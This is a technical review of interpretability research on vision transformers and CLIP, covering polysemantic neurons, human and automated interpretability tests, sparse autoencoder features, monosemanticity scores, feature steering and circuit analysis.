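Ghiasi and colleagues found neurons in CLIP, which learned from captions, that they didn't see in ViTs trained only to classify. A synthetic picture made to activate one neuron in layer 10 showed skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated it most included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. They interpret it as a neuron for morbidity. Another neuron responded to a disco ball, loudspeakers, a record player and a performer, and they interpret it as a neuron for music. Others responded to views from above, many copies of the same object, and images with sharp internal borders, such as before-and-after pictures.

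The morbidity neuron would be polysemantic if judged by appearance alone, since a skeleton looks nothing like a bloody weapon. It counts as monosemantic only because people have a concept that covers both. Sleekness failed to explain the cat-and-car neuron because sleek things such as snakes didn't activate that neuron. Ghiasi and colleagues don't report a similar test for morbidity, which would use images of morbid things that don't look like any of the top photographs, such as a hearse or a funeral wreath. They also chose their examples by hand and don't say how common such neurons are.

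Counts by Dorszewski and colleagues give some independent support. About a quarter of the labelled outputs in CLIP's late layers stood for activities such as golf or cooking, a higher share than in the other models. Captions often mention what people are doing, unlike class labels, which mostly name things.

### Backgrounds and fine detail

One neuron in layer 6 of ViT-B/16 responds to grass together with snow. The photograph that activates it most shows a wolf, but the neuron is active only on the background. Ghiasi and colleagues noticed that the synthetic pictures for ViTs had more realistic backgrounds than those for CNNs, and tested whether ViTs use backgrounds more. They took ImageNet photographs with a box marked around the main object and blanked out either the inside or the outside of the box. The scores are normalised top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as right if the correct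 class is among the model's top five predictions.

| Model | Whole image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 31.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.4 | 93.9 | 28.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0 | 89.7 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9 | 90.7 | 19.7 |

The ViTs did better with either the object or the background missing, so they can use backgrounds well without depending on them more. The rectangular boxes include some background around the object, which may have helped the ViTs on the object-only images.

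In another test, Ghiasi and colleagues removed high frequencies, the fine detail that carries much of an image's texture. ResNets lost accuracy much faster than ViTs did. Both experiments measure whole networks. They show that ViTs and CNNs use different information, but not whether their neurons differ in how many things they respond to.

### Can people tell what activates a neuron?

Researchers who pick out striking neurons may make the rest seem easier to understand than they are. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore chose units at random from nine image models and tested whether other people could make sense of them. A unit was a neuron or, in a CNN, a whole channel (one filter's output across the image). In the ViTs, they took units from the feed-forward layers, following Ghiasi and colleagues.

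Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit.

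When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. ViT and ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, scored lower than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron), but most differences between models were not statistically significant. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference would matter in practice if it reached ten percentage points, and they found none that large. Training on hundreds of millions of captioned images didn't improve scores overall. In both CLIP models, units in later layers were easier to interpret than those in early layers, but this pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet.

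Synthetic pictures helped people less than photographs did for every model the researchers tested them on. The researchers didn't use synthetic pictures for ViTs because they objected to the noise, so the study didn't test the pictures that Ghiasi and colleagues found readable.

The 80% also comes from an easy version of the task, in which the new photographs were the most extreme available. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers instead used photographs from the 99th percentile of activation. People can often recognise what activates a unit most strongly without understanding its weaker responses, where interference and additional meanings would be easiest to miss.

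Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026) found a problem with the task. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. People still did better than the 50% expected from guessing, probably because they could rule out the photograph that resembled the least activating images. Their advantage over guessing was larger for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32.

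| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 23 | 26 |
| Difference as a share of the room left for improvement | 58% | 57% |

Colin and colleagues compare the differences and conclude that the ranking reverses, with the ViT ahead. But ResNet-50 had less room to improve because its baseline was 60%. Dividing each difference by the distance from the baseline to 100%, as in the last row, puts the two models level. Correcting for the baseline therefore removes ResNet-50's lead, but whether the ViT is ahead depends on the correction used.

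### Are ViT neurons more polysemantic?

The human tests don't support the common claim that ViT neurons are more polysemantic than CNN neurons, partly because the tests don't measure polysemanticity. If the nine example images for a neuron include both cats and cars, a participant can correctly choose a new photograph of either over a photograph of a beach. Participants might do worse on a neuron with one subtle meaning.

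To compare more models, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the human participants with a program that measures how similar images look. The program picks the new photograph that looks more like the images that strongly activate a unit and less like those that weakly activate it. For single units, its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 possible given the noise in the human data. They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet had the highest average, and CLIP ViT-B/32, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/32 had the lowest of the nine models from the earlier study.

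ConvNeXt is convolutional, so a low score isn't specific to transformers. More accurate models tended to score lower (correlation −0.54), and both ViTs and ConvNeXt are more accurate than GoogLeNet. Similarly, the score of a single ResNet-50 peaked after the first pass through the training data, then declined as accuracy rose. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that the network first learns detectors for simple things like colours, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise. Readability may therefore fall because features become more complicated rather than because each neuron has more of them.

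They did find that wider layers score higher, which they connect to superposition, since a wider layer has more room to separate its features. This is consistent with the crowding explanation for the unreadable keys. But they warn that width may correlate with other properties, such as depth, and the relation between width and score was weak in one of the two groups of layers they examined.

It is also unclear which ViT units they scored. They describe the units as the linear layers in each attention head and say this follows the 2023 study, but that study used feed-forward layers. If they did score keys, queries and values, the results of Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that scores would be low however interpretable the feed-forward neurons were. The program also has the flaw that Colin and colleagues found, because it too can choose correctly based on the least activating images.

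*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used other computed measures, including one for polysemanticity, and found that ViTs usually scored as less interpretable, as did smaller and less accurate CNNs. This is the best support for the common claim, but the result for weak CNNs goes against the trend across the 835 models, so the ranking seems to depend on the measure. Dorszewski and colleagues found that the average match between units and their labels was 0.21 for ResNet-50 and DINOv2, and 0.17 for CLIP and the supervised ViT. Two transformers of the same size differed as much as a transformer and a CNN, which suggests that training matters too. Colin and colleagues also found differences between training methods when they tested sparse autoencoder features from six ViTs on people.

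So there is no good evidence of a large difference between the two architectures. ViTs clearly do have polysemantic units, however.

### Splitting polysemantic units in DINOv2

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, show examples from the last layer of DINOv2 and separate their meanings by what causes each activation. Like Dorszewski and colleagues, they study the 768 outputs of the feed-forward layer, each of which is a weighted sum of the layer's 3,072 neurons. For the patches that activate an output most, they calculate how much each neuron contributed, then group patches with similar contributions. If patches of dogs and violins activate the same output through different neurons, they end up in different groups.

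In a made-up example, an output has weights of 2, 2 and 1 on three neurons. The neurons have activations of 3, 0 and 1 on a dog patch, and 0, 3 and 1 on a violin patch. The output is 7 for both patches, but the neurons' contributions (weight times activation) differ: they are (6, 0, 1) for the dog and (0, 6, 1) for the violin. The method splits the output into a dog part with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and a violin part with weights (0, 2, 0.5). On the dog patch, the parts give 6.5 and 0.5. The two parts always add up to the original output, so the split doesn't change the network's behavior.

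Bağcı and colleagues split one DINOv2 output into two parts and another into four, each with more coherent top images than the original. Across the whole layer, a score for the similarity of a unit's top images rose from 36.2 to 64.9. In an image-captioning model, they could remove an object, such as a cake, from the caption by suppressing the parts linked to it. This kept more of the other objects in the caption than suppressing whole units did.

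If one set of neurons drives an output's response to dogs and another set drives its response to violins, the output is less likely to be detecting a subtle property that dogs and violins share. But this doesn't establish superposition. The 768 outputs have no privileged basis, so they could mix features simply because the features don't line up with individual outputs.

### Neurons in language models

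Ghiasi and colleagues could make their pictures because pixels vary continuously, so the gradient gives the change in the neuron's activation for a small change in each pixel. Text tokens come from a fixed list, so "cat" can't be changed slightly towards "dog".

Researchers can still use gradients to adjust the vectors that the model looks up for its tokens, but the vector that activates a neuron most usually belongs to no token. Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0), "dog" has (0, 1), and a neuron adds up the two coordinates. Among vectors of length 1, (0.71, 0.71) produces the highest activation, 1.41. No word has that vector, and replacing it with "cat" or "dog" lowers the activation to 1. With many tokens, such replacements can eliminate the effect. Researchers can search for better text by swapping whole tokens, but they mostly collect existing passages that activate a neuron. Like the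 photograph of the lizard on gravel, these passages also contain things unrelated to the activation.

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the reading of such passages for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, such as "movies, characters, and entertainment". A model then predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the explanation alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations (The Decoder, *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*).

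The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI describes most of these neurons as not very interesting. Polysemanticity may explain some of the low scores, but some neurons may also represent a single thing that people have no word for, and GPT-4 was worse than people at explaining neurons. Scores improved when GPT-4 revised its explanations after looking for counterexamples, so some of the low scores were due to GPT-4's explanations rather than the neurons.

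Even good scores may overstate how well an explanation fits a neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts its explanation covers and no others, and whether it affected how the model handled the concept. The most confident explanations still had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations implied.

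The 80% for images and the one in 300 for text come from different tasks, so they don't show that image neurons are much easier to understand. In the image task, people choose between two extreme photographs, with examples in front of them and a 50% chance of guessing right. In the text task, a model uses a single phrase to predict how strongly a neuron responds to every token. An image neuron with two meanings could easily pass the image test, while a text neuron with two meanings would tend to fail the text test unless the phrase mentioned both.

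## Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Sparse autoencoders are an alternative to interpreting single neurons in vision transformers, and researchers first made them work on text. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail and argued that its typical feature was interpretable, unlike many of the neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and its reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. It contained features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for brain science, and steering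 with features changed the model's output in the expected way.

### Fry's experiment on the class token

In 2024, Hugo Fry was among the first to train a sparse autoencoder on a vision transformer, and the method worked with almost no adjustment. He used the class token from a late layer of CLIP's ViT-Large, where he expected more abstract features. The residual stream there has 1,024 dimensions, and his dictionary had 65,536 features, 64 times as many. He trained it on roughly one million ImageNet photographs, with one activation vector per photograph.

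On average, 26 features were active per image, and the reconstructions explained 86% of the variance. Many features were surprisingly abstract. One responded to things from around the First World War, including an ocean liner and a biplane, and another to the 1950s. Others responded to France, Turkey and Italy. The top images for Italy included a page of Italian writing and a photograph of a dog, watermarked with a web address ending in ".it". Other features responded to taxidermy, Harry Potter, and animals eating other animals.

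Top images can mislead, so Fry also made synthetic pictures for a few features he picked by hand. The one for tennis contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters ATP, the initials of the men's professional tour. A commenter pointed out that a game Fry had also made was better evidence. Players see only the features that are active on a hidden image and have to guess what it shows. The image determines which features they see, so Fry could not hand-pick them, but he gave no figures for how often players guessed right.

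He also looked at the images that most activate each neuron in the feed-forward layer just before the point he studied. All the neurons seemed polysemantic, typically responding to three or four unrelated subjects. This is consistent with the 80% accuracy that Zimmermann and colleagues measured for single units, because people can pass that test on a neuron with several meanings.

Fry tested whether the features were just individual neurons. Each neuron adds to the residual stream along a fixed direction, so he calculated the cosine similarity between each feature and its closest neuron. For random directions, this similarity was between 0.08 and 0.14. About half the features were no closer to any neuron than a random direction would be. The other half had a similarity above 0.14, usually with fewer than five neurons. But at a cosine of 0.14, the neuron's direction accounts for only 2% of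 the feature's squared length, so even the features that Fry counts as aligned may have little in common with any one neuron.

### Thousands of copies of one feature

The vast majority of the 65,536 features belonged to a cluster of features that were rarely active, and the images that did activate them had nothing obvious in common. Their encoder directions were almost parallel, so Fry counts the whole cluster as a single feature. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar cluster in a language model.

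The cluster makes the average of 26 active features per image less informative. In a smaller dictionary of 16,384 features, which had about the same average, Fry found one image that activated 6,458 features. If one image in a thousand did this, those images would add more than 6 to the average.

Fry attributes the cluster to a dictionary that was too large for the data. ImageNet has only 1,000 classes, and 118 of them are breeds of dog, so a dog feature is active on more than a tenth of the images and is hardly sparse. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, but he suspects that a fairly small number of features can rebuild most of its activations on ImageNet, and that the rest of the dictionary is not needed. Shrinking the dictionary to a quarter of its size left much the same cluster.

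The size of a dictionary is therefore weak evidence of how many features a network stores. Fry's dictionary had 64 features per dimension because he chose that number. Testing for superposition requires removing the duplicates and checking whether more distinct features remain than the 1,024 dimensions.

### Why a million images were enough

The commenters, several of whom worked on language models, were surprised that a million activation vectors were enough. One wrote that even small language models need about a thousand times as many. Fry was also surprised, because he saw no reason why CLIP's representation of an image should be simpler than a text describing it.

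One commenter suggested that images may offer fewer useful shallow patterns than text, so abstract concepts make up more of what a vision model represents. A language model can predict a great deal from patterns such as which words tend to follow each other, and a dictionary for text has to cover all of them. The commenter also wondered whether this difference was due to ImageNet rather than vision in general.

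A side result supports the second explanation. When Fry ran CLIP on the autoencoder's reconstructions, it became slightly better at matching ImageNet photographs with captions of the form "A photo of a …", although reconstruction errors normally make a model worse. A commenter proposed, and Fry agreed, that the autoencoder had mostly left out features that help on CLIP's own training data but reduce accuracy on ImageNet. If this is right, a million images were enough because the autoencoder only had to learn the small part of CLIP that ImageNet uses. Fry wanted to repeat the experiment on LAION-400M, a far broader set of internet images, but it was unavailable. If a dictionary trained on those images also needed only a million of them, that would suggest that the small number is due to vision itself rather than to ImageNet's narrow range.

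The choice of token probably also matters. A class token summarizes a whole image, while a dictionary for text must reconstruct the activations on every token, including punctuation and word fragments.

### A score for monosemanticity

Fry judged his features by eye. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) instead used a monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a unit resemble each other. The calculation has four steps.

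1. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, turns every image into a vector. The similarity sₙₘ of images n and m is the cosine similarity of their vectors.
2. The unit's activations are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result for image n aₙ.
3. Each pair of images gets the weight aₙaₘ, which is large only if both images activate the unit strongly.
4. The score is the weighted average of the similarities over all pairs of different images:

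MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

(The paper's formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but its text describes a weighted average, and its scores of up to 1.00 would hardly be possible otherwise.)

Suppose two images show parrots and a third shows a ruler. The parrot images have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler image. A feature with activations of 1 and 0.8 on the parrots and 0 on the ruler gives all the weight to the pair of parrots, so it scores 0.8. A neuron with activations of 1 and 0.5 on the parrots and 1 on the ruler scores (0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1)/2 = 0.275.

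Pach and colleagues trained Matryoshka autoencoders on the class token of a CLIP ViT-Large, with about 20 features active per image. In this type of autoencoder, the first part of the dictionary must rebuild the activations by itself, and so must each larger part. The table gives the autoencoders' scores for CLIP's final output, which has 768 entries.

| Units | Average score, judged by DINOv2 | Best, judged by DINOv2 | Average, judged by a smaller CLIP | Best, judged by a smaller CLIP |
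|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Dictionary of the same size | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| 4 times as large | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 16 times as large | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 64 times as large | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The paper emphasises the best scores, where the contrast is between 0.01 and 1.00. The average scores show a much smaller gain, which shrinks again in the largest dictionaries. A feature active on only two images gets their similarity as its score. This may be why the largest dictionaries contain both the highest scores and the lowest, some of which are below zero.

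The best and worst neurons both score 0.01, which is odd because some should be clearer than others. The likely reason is that the neurons are active to some degree on nearly every image. After rescaling, an ordinary image might have an activation of about 0.5, so every pair of ordinary images gets a weight of about 0.25. The 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set form 1.25 billion pairs, and a neuron's top 16 images account for only 120 of them. Even if all 16 showed parrots, the score would stay close to the average similarity of two random photographs. The low scores therefore show that the neurons are not sparse, but they don't show that each neuron mixes several subjects. These "neurons" are also entries of CLIP's output or of its residual stream, which have no privileged basis.

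Even when the dictionary had only as many features as the layer has dimensions, about 90% of its features scored higher than the neurons. Much of the improvement therefore comes from finding better directions and keeping them sparse. This would be possible even if CLIP did not use superposition to store more features than the layer has dimensions.

Greater sparsity also raised the average score but made the reconstructions less accurate. With one active feature per image, the score averaged 0.37 and the reconstructions explained 31% of the variance. With 50 active features, the score averaged 0.07 and the reconstructions explained 75%.

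To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed 71 people the top 16 images of two units side by side and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. They took the majority vote on each of 1,000 pairs. When the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, the majority picked the higher-scoring unit only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. This rose to more than 90% when the scores differed by more than 0.5.

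### Concepts that look varied

Fry's Italy feature would probably do badly on this score. A page of writing and a dog with a watermark look nothing alike, and DINOv2, which learned without captions, is unlikely to give them similar vectors. The score can't distinguish a feature that mixes unrelated things from one for an abstract concept, or from one for a simple visual property such as pixelation, which can occur in a picture of anything. This may partly explain why features from the middle of CLIP had average scores of only 0.03 to 0.06.

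In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) tested country features with images chosen to rule out broader meanings. One CLIP feature responded to the skyline of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana. It did not respond to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag, which rules out "South America" and "flags" as its meaning.

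Stevens and colleagues found no such country features in DINOv2. The closest DINOv2 match to CLIP's Brazil feature responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. They also found a CLIP feature for accidents that covered car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, and found no equivalent in DINOv2. They conclude that CLIP learns from captions to group things that look different. The examples are few, and a feature missing from one dictionary could still exist in the model, but the conclusion agrees with what Ghiasi and colleagues saw in CLIP's neurons.

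Another way to allow for varied concepts is to use an existing system of categories. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree, with "corgi" under "dog". For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category containing them all. The feature's coverage is the share of that category's classes that activate it. A feature active on three of four whale classes has a coverage of 0.75. If it were also active on the accordion class, its coverage would fall close to zero, because the smallest category that includes both whales and accordions contains far more classes.

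In dictionaries trained on all 40 layers of a large DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the model's 61,440 original neurons. In one late layer, features matched whole categories such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. So DINOv2 groups things into categories broader than single classes, at least when their members look somewhat alike. But these features make up only about 0.1% of the dictionaries, and the measure would not count a feature for Italy or the 1950s, because those aren't categories of object.

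The monosemanticity score also depends heavily on the encoder used to measure similarity. In the table above, the score for CLIP's neurons rises from 0.01 to 0.48 when only that encoder changes. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared dictionaries for two models, VideoMAE and DINOv2. When each model was used to measure the similarity for its own features, VideoMAE scored about 0.97 and DINOv2 between 0.32 and 0.37. When CLIP was used for both, their scores were nearly identical, at about 0.68. Comparisons between models are therefore unreliable unless they all use the same outside encoder, and even then the results depend on which encoder is chosen. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs no outside encoder or labels.

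In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) checked whether the monosemanticity score agrees with other measures. They trained 27 autoencoders on the patches of three vision transformers and had a language model describe features from captions of the patches. The language model then used each description to predict the feature's activations on new images. The quality of these predictions had no clear relation to the monosemanticity score, and neither measure was strongly related to sparsity or reconstruction quality. The captions lose a lot of visual detail, so a poor prediction doesn't prove that a feature is unclear. Still, two measures meant to capture interpretability should agree more than this, and the disagreement adds to wider doubts about whether autoencoders find a model's real features.

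### Removing a feature

All these measures describe what activates a feature, whereas steering tests whether the model uses it. Stevens and colleagues do this in six steps. They encode the activation vector x into feature strengths and rebuild it as x̂, record the error x − x̂, change one strength from f to f′, decode again, add the error back, and compare the model's output with the original. The error has to go back in because otherwise the output could change simply because the reconstruction is imperfect. With it, everything except the chosen feature cancels, and the new vector is

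x′ = x + (f′ − f)d

where d is the feature's direction.

In one example, a classifier using CLIP correctly identified a blue jay. Stevens and colleagues selected the bird's wing, found a feature that responds to blue feathers, and reduced its activation. The classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another example, they trained a simple classifier on DINOv2's patch representations to label each region of a picture, then suppressed a feature for sand throughout the picture. The classifier relabelled the beach as earth or water and kept its other labels the same.

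Stevens and colleagues take the unchanged regions as a sign that the features are independent of each other, but the method partly explains why those regions don't change. Where there is no sand, the sand feature should already be at or near zero, so setting it to zero changes little. The relabelling of the beach is better evidence because the new labels are sensible second choices. Both are selected examples, however, and Stevens and colleagues give no success rate.

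In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report a test on typographic attacks, in which someone writes "tiger" on a photograph of something else and CLIP classifies it as a tiger. From 49,152 features, they selected 495 that either became more active when they added writing to images or had directions similar to those that did. Setting these to zero raised CLIP's accuracy on one set of attacked images from 54% to 79%, and on two others from 66% to 72% and from 63% to 67%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points. They selected the features by a rule and measured the effect on separate images, so the results are stronger evidence that CLIP uses these directions to read text than a handful of examples would be.

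Other gains were smaller. Blond hair tends to influence CLIP's predictions of celebrities' gender. Removing features for blondness raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%, while removing CLIP's original neurons raised it to at most 78.9%. On images of birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds, removing background features raised the lowest group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6%.

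### Steering CLIP towards a word

Joseph and colleagues also increased the strength of individual features. For each image, they had CLIP assign a probability to every word in a 5,000-word vocabulary, then set one feature to a strength of 150 on all patches and looked at how the probabilities changed. They chose 150 because larger values made no further difference.

Their measure of steerability is based on the squared changes in probability. A feature that moves all the probability to one word has a steerability of about 1. One that divides it equally among n words has a steerability of n × (1/n)² = 1/n, so ten words give 0.1, which they used as the cut-off. In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 (11%) passed. About 100 scored close to 1, including one that shifted CLIP's prediction to "dragon" whatever the image. A helicopter feature spread the probability over related words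 such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

The measure doesn't account for what the words mean. A feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores the same ½ as one that promotes "aircraft" and "aviation", so a steerable feature may still be polysemantic, as Joseph and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that fails may still have a clear meaning that the 5,000 words don't cover.

At such a high strength, the test may measure a feature's direction more than how CLIP uses the feature. Layer 11 is the model's last layer. If the added direction is large enough, it outweighs everything else in the vector, and the output is nearly the same for every image. The feature then counts as steerable if its direction happens to point towards a word.

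Features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words and neurons to about 50. But Joseph and colleagues tested a quarter of each, or about 12,000 features and only 192 of the stream's 768 entries, so they reached one word for every 22 features and one for every 4 neurons. The proportion of steerable units was also similar, at 10 to 15% for both. Features still offer more control over the model, because all 768 neurons would reach only about 200 words at the same rate. Showing that the autoencoder found especially useful directions, and not just many of them, would require steering with 12,000 random directions as well.

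### Steering LLaVA through CLIP

LLaVA is a language model that receives images through CLIP's vision encoder. Pach and colleagues used it to test whether CLIP's features keep their meaning when another model uses them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on individual tokens from a late layer of CLIP and inserted it between the encoder and the language model. They then set one feature to a chosen value on every token, without changing the language model.

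Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. At first, the poem mentioned the colour white. As they increased the value of a pencil feature, the poem took on the qualities of a pencil and was eventually only about pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. When they lowered the value of a knife feature, LLaVA first described the knives on a cutting board as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still mentioned the board and the strawberries.

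They also tested the first 1,000 features in the dictionary, rather than selected examples. They set each feature to 100 in turn, showed LLaVA the white image, and asked it to describe the image in one word. They then used CLIP to measure the similarity between that word and the 16 images that activate the feature most. The similarity averaged 0.212 without steering and 0.259 with it. ImageNet photographs have an average similarity of 0.185 to a random class name and 0.283 to the right one, so steering moved the answers from about a quarter of the way between a random label and a correct one to about three quarters. The result was nearly the same in a test of only ten features that used ImageNet photographs instead of the white image.

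## 6,600 hand-labelled image features and the circuits they form

Most of the experiments on CLIP looked at one layer at a time, usually a late one. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University followed features through almost the whole depth of three models of the same size: a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. They labelled 6,600 features by hand, then estimated which features in one layer drive which features in the next. A circuit is a set of connected features that together produce some result.

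The features came from TopK autoencoders trained on every token of the ImageNet photographs, with a separate dictionary for each layer. Deeper layers needed larger dictionaries or more active features to reach the same reconstruction error, except for the last two, which needed less.

### Rating features and neurons blind

Early features often activate on a single patch, so the photographs that activate them most can look unrelated. Kim and colleagues therefore showed the most activating patches beside the whole photographs, much as researchers who study text highlight the most activating tokens. They also showed which ImageNet classes each feature was linked to.

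For each layer, the researchers drew 640 units at random from the features and the neurons, and rated them without knowing which were which. A unit scored 1 if the rater thought its examples made sense together, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 for "no". People who study interpretability might be too ready to see patterns, so 16 students with no background in the field did the same task for about two hours each.

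Both groups rated features clearly higher than neurons in every layer. Scores were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. The paper gives the averages for each layer only as a chart.

A "yes" means that a person could think of a description for the strongest examples, which is a less demanding test than the prediction task Zimmermann and colleagues used. The neurons were also a weak baseline, since they appear to be entries of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The feed-forward neurons would have been a stronger baseline.

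Many features in the middle layers stood for things that people rarely name, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. Raters could identify some of these, but only with a lot of effort. Some middle-layer features may also be hard to interpret because sparse features fit those layers less well. When Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues rebuilt the outputs of CLIP's feed-forward layers from sparse features, the reconstructions explained at least 96% of the variance in the first and last layers, but only about 86% around layers 7 to 9.

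### What the features respond to

Kim and colleagues labelled 200 features per layer and sorted them into eleven categories. The total of 6,600 corresponds to 11 of the 12 layers in each model, and the paper's features run from layer 0 to layer 10.

The line, shape, colour and texture categories cover simple patterns. "Object" covers anything concrete and identifiable, from the sky to a dog's nose, while "semantic" covers concepts that are consistent across images but hard to name in a word. Background features are active on everything except the main object, and positional features are active on a fixed part of the image, whatever the image shows. The remaining categories are for polysemantic features, features that nobody could interpret, and features that fit no other category.

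In all three models, features for colours and lines were common in early layers and features for objects were common in late ones. Dorszewski and colleagues had found the same order with automatic labels.

The ViT's division of images into patches affects its early features. One feature in layer 0 detects L-shaped corners, but not when the border between two patches cuts through them. A CNN avoids this problem because its filters slide across the image. Later ViT features combine information from many patches and depend less on where the patch borders fall. One in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animals.

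### Curve detectors

Curve detectors are probably the best-studied neurons in InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines that face a particular way. To test one, researchers draw artificial curves at many angles and plot its activation against the angle. The plot, called a tuning curve, peaks at the angle the neuron detects.

Kim and colleagues repeated this test on the supervised ViT. They made images with a curve in every patch and recorded each feature's highest activation for each angle. Each curve feature in the second layer responded most strongly to a particular angle, and together the features covered all angles. A network without sliding filters can therefore learn the same kind of curve-feature family as a CNN. The plots don't show whether a feature responds more to tight bends or gentle ones, because the researchers took the highest activation over all curvatures.

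The family of curve detectors in InceptionV1 had seemed incomplete, because no neuron responded to curves at certain angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers and found curve features that filled several of the gaps. This is good evidence that studying neurons one at a time can miss features, because researchers could tell from the gaps what to look for before anyone trained an autoencoder. It doesn't establish that the curve detectors' layer has more features than neurons, since Gorton didn't count the features.

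Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on total activation. In these, the third feature was weaker and the other two were stronger.

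The penalty could have this effect even if the network used a double-curve feature. Representing a curve as "one of these two orientations" plus a correction takes more total activation than using one feature for the exact orientation, so a stronger penalty favours the specific features. The single-curve features are still easier to interpret, but the experiment can't show which kind of feature is closer to what the network uses.

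Gorton had trained these autoencoders only on the layer's branch with 5 by 5 filters, expecting each feature to stay within one branch. Dictionaries for the whole layer later showed that many features are spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch had only about 80% of its weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but a dictionary for one branch will miss parts of other features.

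### Position detectors

Position detectors were already known from language models, where Voita and colleagues had found neurons that respond to a token's place in the text and ignore its meaning. Kim and colleagues looked for them in the ViT using the same measure, the mutual information between a feature's activity and the patch's position:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [ fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f)) ]

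T is the number of patches, fₚ is how often the feature is active on patch p, and f is how often it is active overall. A feature that is equally common on every patch scores 0. With natural logarithms, a feature that is always active on one row of a 14 by 14 grid and never elsewhere scores 0.26. The researchers counted every feature scoring above 0.05 as a position detector.

In early layers, these features were active on particular rows, columns or small areas. In deeper layers their areas were more diffuse, probably because attention had mixed information from different positions. Together they covered the whole image.

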